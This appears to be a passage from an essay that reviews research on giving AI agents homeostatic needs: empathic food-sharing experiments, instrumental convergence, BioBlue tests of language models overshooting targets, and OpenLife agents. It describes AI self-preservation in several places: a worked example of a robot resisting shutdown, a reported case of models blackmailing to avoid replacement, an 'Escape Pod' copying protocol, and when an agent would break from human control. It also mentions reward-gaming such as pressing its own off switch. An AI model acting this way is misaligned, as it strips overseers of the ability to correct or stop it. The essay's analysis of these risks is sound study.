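Other researchers think needs would make agents more trustworthy. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that people can instil values only in a system that can value things, and that programs on ordinary digital computers can't. Kiefer expects such programs to exploit loopholes in their rewards, like a cleaning robot that turns off its camera to avoid registering mess. But needs don't prevent this, since a homeostatic agent can learn to lower its estimated hunger without eating.

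Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, offer a fuller argument. They start from two conditions, which they name after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that an agent's sensors, motors and decision-making are part of its environment, which can therefore damage them. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent drifts towards states from which it can't recover unless it does something about it. Their argument then runs as follows:

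1. An agent that has to last a long time in an unpredictable world can't prepare for each danger separately, so it does best to keep many options open.
2. Other agents can widen its options or close them off, so it needs to understand what they can do and what they depend on.
3. Keeping a reliable partner able to act protects the agent's own options.
4. The agent controls even its own body imperfectly, so the difference between its body and a reliable partner is one of degree, and it may come to protect the partner as part of itself.

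The third step gives the agent a reason to look after others only while they are useful, as a farmer looks after a tractor. The fourth step is supposed to provide a reason that outlasts usefulness, but it is the least secure. An agent may treat something almost as part of its body and still discard it when it stops being useful, as someone might throw away a cracked walking stick after using it every day.

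Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment with an agent and a pet, based on the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in the states an agent takes into account. When those states included the pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more. The agent had no separate instruction to help, but including the pet's states already gave it a reason to let the pet move.

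### When agents shared food

Two papers by the same researchers tested more directly whether needs lead to care. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based their design on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and can't act. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 0.1 probability of becoming low at each step. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy high.

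The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In some conditions Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the partner's drive:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

A hungry partner then raises the possessor's drive by about 1.5. Separately, the study varied whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy, and trained 20 possessors in each of the four conditions.

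| | Not coupled | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Can't observe the partner's energy | Rarely shares | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Can observe the partner's energy | Rarely shares | Shares mainly when the partner is hungry |

Observing the partner's need was therefore not enough for the possessor to share food. It helped a coupled possessor time its gifts, but an uncoupled one still had no reason to give. The same held when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, and when both agents moved around a field and occasionally had accidents that left them unable to move. In the field, a coupled agent fetched food for its stranded partner.

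The rules make the uncoupled possessor's behaviour more surprising. A run ended for both agents if either stayed at low energy for ten steps, so the possessor had to feed its partner to keep running itself. If the partner started with high energy, a possessor that always ate would last only about 20 steps on average. One that alternated between eating and passing food could have kept both agents running indefinitely.

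This is probably because the reward was again the fall in drive, so a possessor would lose nothing when a run ended while it was well fed. A possessor rewarded for every step it stayed in operation might have learned to share without any coupling. The experiments show that a need for food doesn't by itself lead an agent to help another, but they don't rule out that a goal of staying in operation would.

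They also don't show why the helper should have needs of its own. When both agents are hungry, eating the food lowers a coupled possessor's drive by about 2.9, while passing it lowers that drive by only 1.5, so the possessor has reason to feed itself first. A possessor whose only drive was its partner's would pass the food every time.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man stopped the possessor from directly observing its partner's energy level. Each agent instead displayed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner, and sharing developed as its estimates improved. This works because both agents express hunger in the same way, so a care robot that learned to recognise its own low battery would learn little about how a person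 looks when in pain.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling results in support of their view. The results show that an agent will help another if its drive includes the other's needs. But the experimenters wrote this coupling into the drive, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to develop it on their own.

### Survival as a means and as an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because it can do little for its goal if it is shut down or lacks resources. Researchers now call this instrumental convergence. An agent can therefore resist shutdown without having any needs. Masumori and colleagues point to a 2025 report from Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

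An agent that has survival as a final goal may have reason to resist a shutdown that would serve its other goals. Suppose a robot values a successful delivery of medicine at 10 points. If it keeps running, it has an 80 per cent chance of success. If people switch it off and send a newer robot, the chance is 95 per cent. A robot that cares only about the delivery expects 8 points from staying on and 9.5 from shutdown, so it has reason to let people switch it off. If it also values staying in operation at 5 points, it expects 13 points from staying on and has reason to resist, even though the patient would then be less likely to get the medicine.

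The first robot would also resist if nobody were going to send a replacement, which is Omohundro's point. But unlike the second robot, it would no longer have a reason to resist once the medicine arrived, or once people showed it that another robot would do better.

An agent with a fixed task has reason to resist correction that changes the task, since its later self would no longer pursue the old one. An agent whose only final goal is survival could accept any new task that didn't make it more likely to stop running. However, it would resist changes that made it easier to switch off or made it care less about staying on, and these may be the changes that people most want to make.

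Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They add that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They also expect a vulnerable agent to learn that some damage can't be undone and so to avoid reckless gambles.

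Caution about irreversible damage would be valuable, but the same caution would apply to the agent's own permanent shutdown, which is as irreversible as anything that can happen to it. An agent can also have a stake in the world without having a stake in what people need. A computer needs electricity and cooling, for example, but it doesn't need breathable air.

However, needs don't always make survival a final goal. Under Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, an agent at its set point loses nothing if people switch it off, because the meals it misses would only have relieved hunger that it now avoids. A hungry agent that expects a meal would lose the reward from eating it, so people might meet little resistance if they fed the agent before shutting it down. But an agent with access to its own off switch might learn to press it after every meal.

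### Can an agent have enough?

A need for food has a limit, and some researchers see this as a reason to prefer homeostatic goals. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a LessWrong post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises an earlier argument by Pihlakas. The argument is that an agent that maximises something always has a reason to get more of it, whereas a homeostatic agent aims for a range, and exceeding that range harms what it is regulating. On this view, each goal matters less at the margin, so the agent has less incentive to take extreme action.

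This is true of the need itself but not of the means of meeting it. An agent might use 10 units of energy a day and be content whenever it has that day's supply. Each morning, with probability 0.9, it receives a delivery large enough to refill any reserve it keeps. If it keeps no reserve, it dies the first time a delivery is missed.

| Reserve | Missed deliveries in a row that would kill it | Chance of lasting a year |
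|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | About 2 in 10^17 |
| 20 units | 3 | 72% |
| 40 units | 5 | 99.7% |
| 60 units | 7 | 99.997% |

The agent never aims to consume more than 10 units a day, but it benefits greatly from storing several times that amount. Each addition helps less than the one before, so if storing energy has any downside, the agent will eventually stop adding to its store. This is an advantage over an agent that tries to get as much energy as possible.

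As the agent's reserve grows, people account for more of the remaining danger. With 60 units in reserve, the agent has only about a 0.003 per cent chance each year of dying from missed deliveries. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that someone takes the whole reserve. The theft is fatal if the next delivery fails, which adds an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, about 30 times the risk from missed deliveries alone. Guarding the reserve now reduces the agent's risk of death more than enlarging it does. If survival is a final goal, a 1 per cent chance that people will switch the agent off is an even greater danger.

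Some designs include this kind of foresight deliberately. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) propose an agent that, when it has no pressing need, looks for activities that will help it meet future needs. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that the need to stay within safe limits over a long period leads an agent to maximise its control over the future. Such an agent may seek control without limit, even though its original need can be satisfied.

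A designer could limit stockpiling by making the agent plan only a few days ahead. In the example, an agent that planned three days ahead would have no use for more than 30 units in total. But planning less far ahead would also weaken the agent's reason to care, because Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument for care depends on long planning. An agent that ignores next year has little reason to protect a partner it will need then.

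### Testing whether language models stop at enough

An agent with a limited goal still has to keep to the limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, could do this. Each model had to keep a randomly fluctuating number close to a target, in ten trials of 100 steps. At each step it chose how much to add, then saw its rewards and the new number. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but if the number was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of that distance.

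Both models mostly succeeded with one number. With two independent numbers, they often kept both under control for a while, then let one grow far beyond its target. In one trial GPT-4o-mini did well for about 40 steps but finished with one number 227 units above its target of 100. In another it added larger and larger amounts, until it was adding 325 units at a time to a number already more than 10,000 above its target. That step earned 325 points but lost about 110,000.

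Another test had no upper limit but rewarded balance. The models divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, and each unit added to a total was worth less as that total grew. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units evenly at first, then put all 10 into the same total for about 90 steps. By the end, those 10 units earned about 0.9 points per step, whereas they would have earned about 6.3 in the other total.

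Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble those of an agent that maximises a single quantity without limit. They don't claim that the models have such a goal, and they suggest several other causes. One is that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, which would fit the steady increases of 5 units in the trial that ran away fastest. The paper reports selected failures rather than failure rates, so it isn't clear how common each pattern was.

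Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. A runaway number also had no effect on the model itself, so the tests show whether a model can follow a limited goal, not whether it would limit a need of its own. They still show that an agent can exceed a limit written into its goal, even when the penalty for doing so is described at every step.

### Agents that depend on people

Masumori and colleagues suggest that dependence could help keep agents safe. They propose treating alignment as compatibility between what different parties need to persist, rather than as obedience. An OpenLife agent relies on money, online platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents, so it has a reason not to damage any of them. By mid-June 2026, the researchers had seen no agent try to seize resources or bypass its containment. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because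 people controlled the agents' resources and could halt any agent.

One would expect good behaviour from agents that can't yet support themselves, whatever their goals. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to last another year, and people will keep it running with a probability of 95 per cent if it cooperates. It should cooperate if its chance of lasting the year after breaking away is 10 per cent, but break away if that chance is 97 per cent. Only its ability to look after itself has to change between the two cases, so good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

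A participant in *Questioning Computationalism*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that AI would have to replace the whole global economy before it stopped depending on people. That may be true of people in general, but an agent that wants to avoid correction only has to stop depending on the people who would correct it. It could buy electricity and computing from companies that knew nothing about it.

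OpenLife's agents have already taken a small step in this direction by building what they called an Escape Pod protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agrees that its host machine has failed. They meant it as mutual aid after a failure, but the group might have trouble telling a failed machine from one that people switched off on purpose.

An agent may also come to depend on the wrong people. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key for an online service from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues don't attribute this to the agent's budget, but an agent short of money would have more reason than most to accept such offers, and anyone who kept it supplied could influence what it did.

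*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also rejects simple obedience, because following orders literally can be unsafe when people's wishes are incomplete or conflicting. It instead proposes "conditional mutualism" under governance, drawing on research which holds that useful systems must remain open to interruption, modification and correction. This position is more cautious because people would still have the means to correct an agent that no longer gained anything from cooperating. People could also try to keep an agent dependent, for instance by controlling its access to computing, but this would restrain an agent without needs just as well.

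### Could agents with needs be harmed?

Giving agents needs may endanger the agents as well as people. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a simulated agent that has several needs and learns to meet them from resources it finds. According to the theory behind it, an organism feels a need only when it is unsure of meeting it and has to act voluntarily, as when someone who normally breathes without noticing becomes short of breath. When the agent wrongly infers how to meet its needs, it moves closer to ceasing to exist, and the paper says this registers as "distressing feelings".

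This depends on accepting that anything which regulates its needs in the right way has feelings. The paper describes the agent as similar in many ways to any program that learns to play a computer game. If so, either many game-playing programs may also have feelings or the remaining differences between them and the agent matter a great deal. If Suri is right that motivation doesn't require consciousness, engineers could build agents that have needs but don't suffer when those needs go unmet. The metabolic account of norms doesn't settle whether such agents would feel anything, because it implies that starvation is bad for a bacterium but not that the bacterium has feelings.

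*AGI Needs Hunger* has a harder time avoiding the problem because it predicts that hunger will help produce consciousness. Agents that learn from scarcity usually fail many times before they succeed, and the uncoupled possessors in Yoshida and Man's experiments never learned to keep their partners from starving. If artificial hunger did produce feelings, this training could cause suffering on a large scale. Engineers could reduce the risk by stopping each run well before the store was empty, but this would also remove some of the scarcity that the paper presents as necessary.

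Kiefer's proposal would also make the loss more serious. Under it, real motivation requires software that cannot survive without its hardware, so people couldn't restore the agent from a backup. This would make it harder for the agent to escape shutdown by copying itself, but anyone who shut it down by mistake could not undo the harm.
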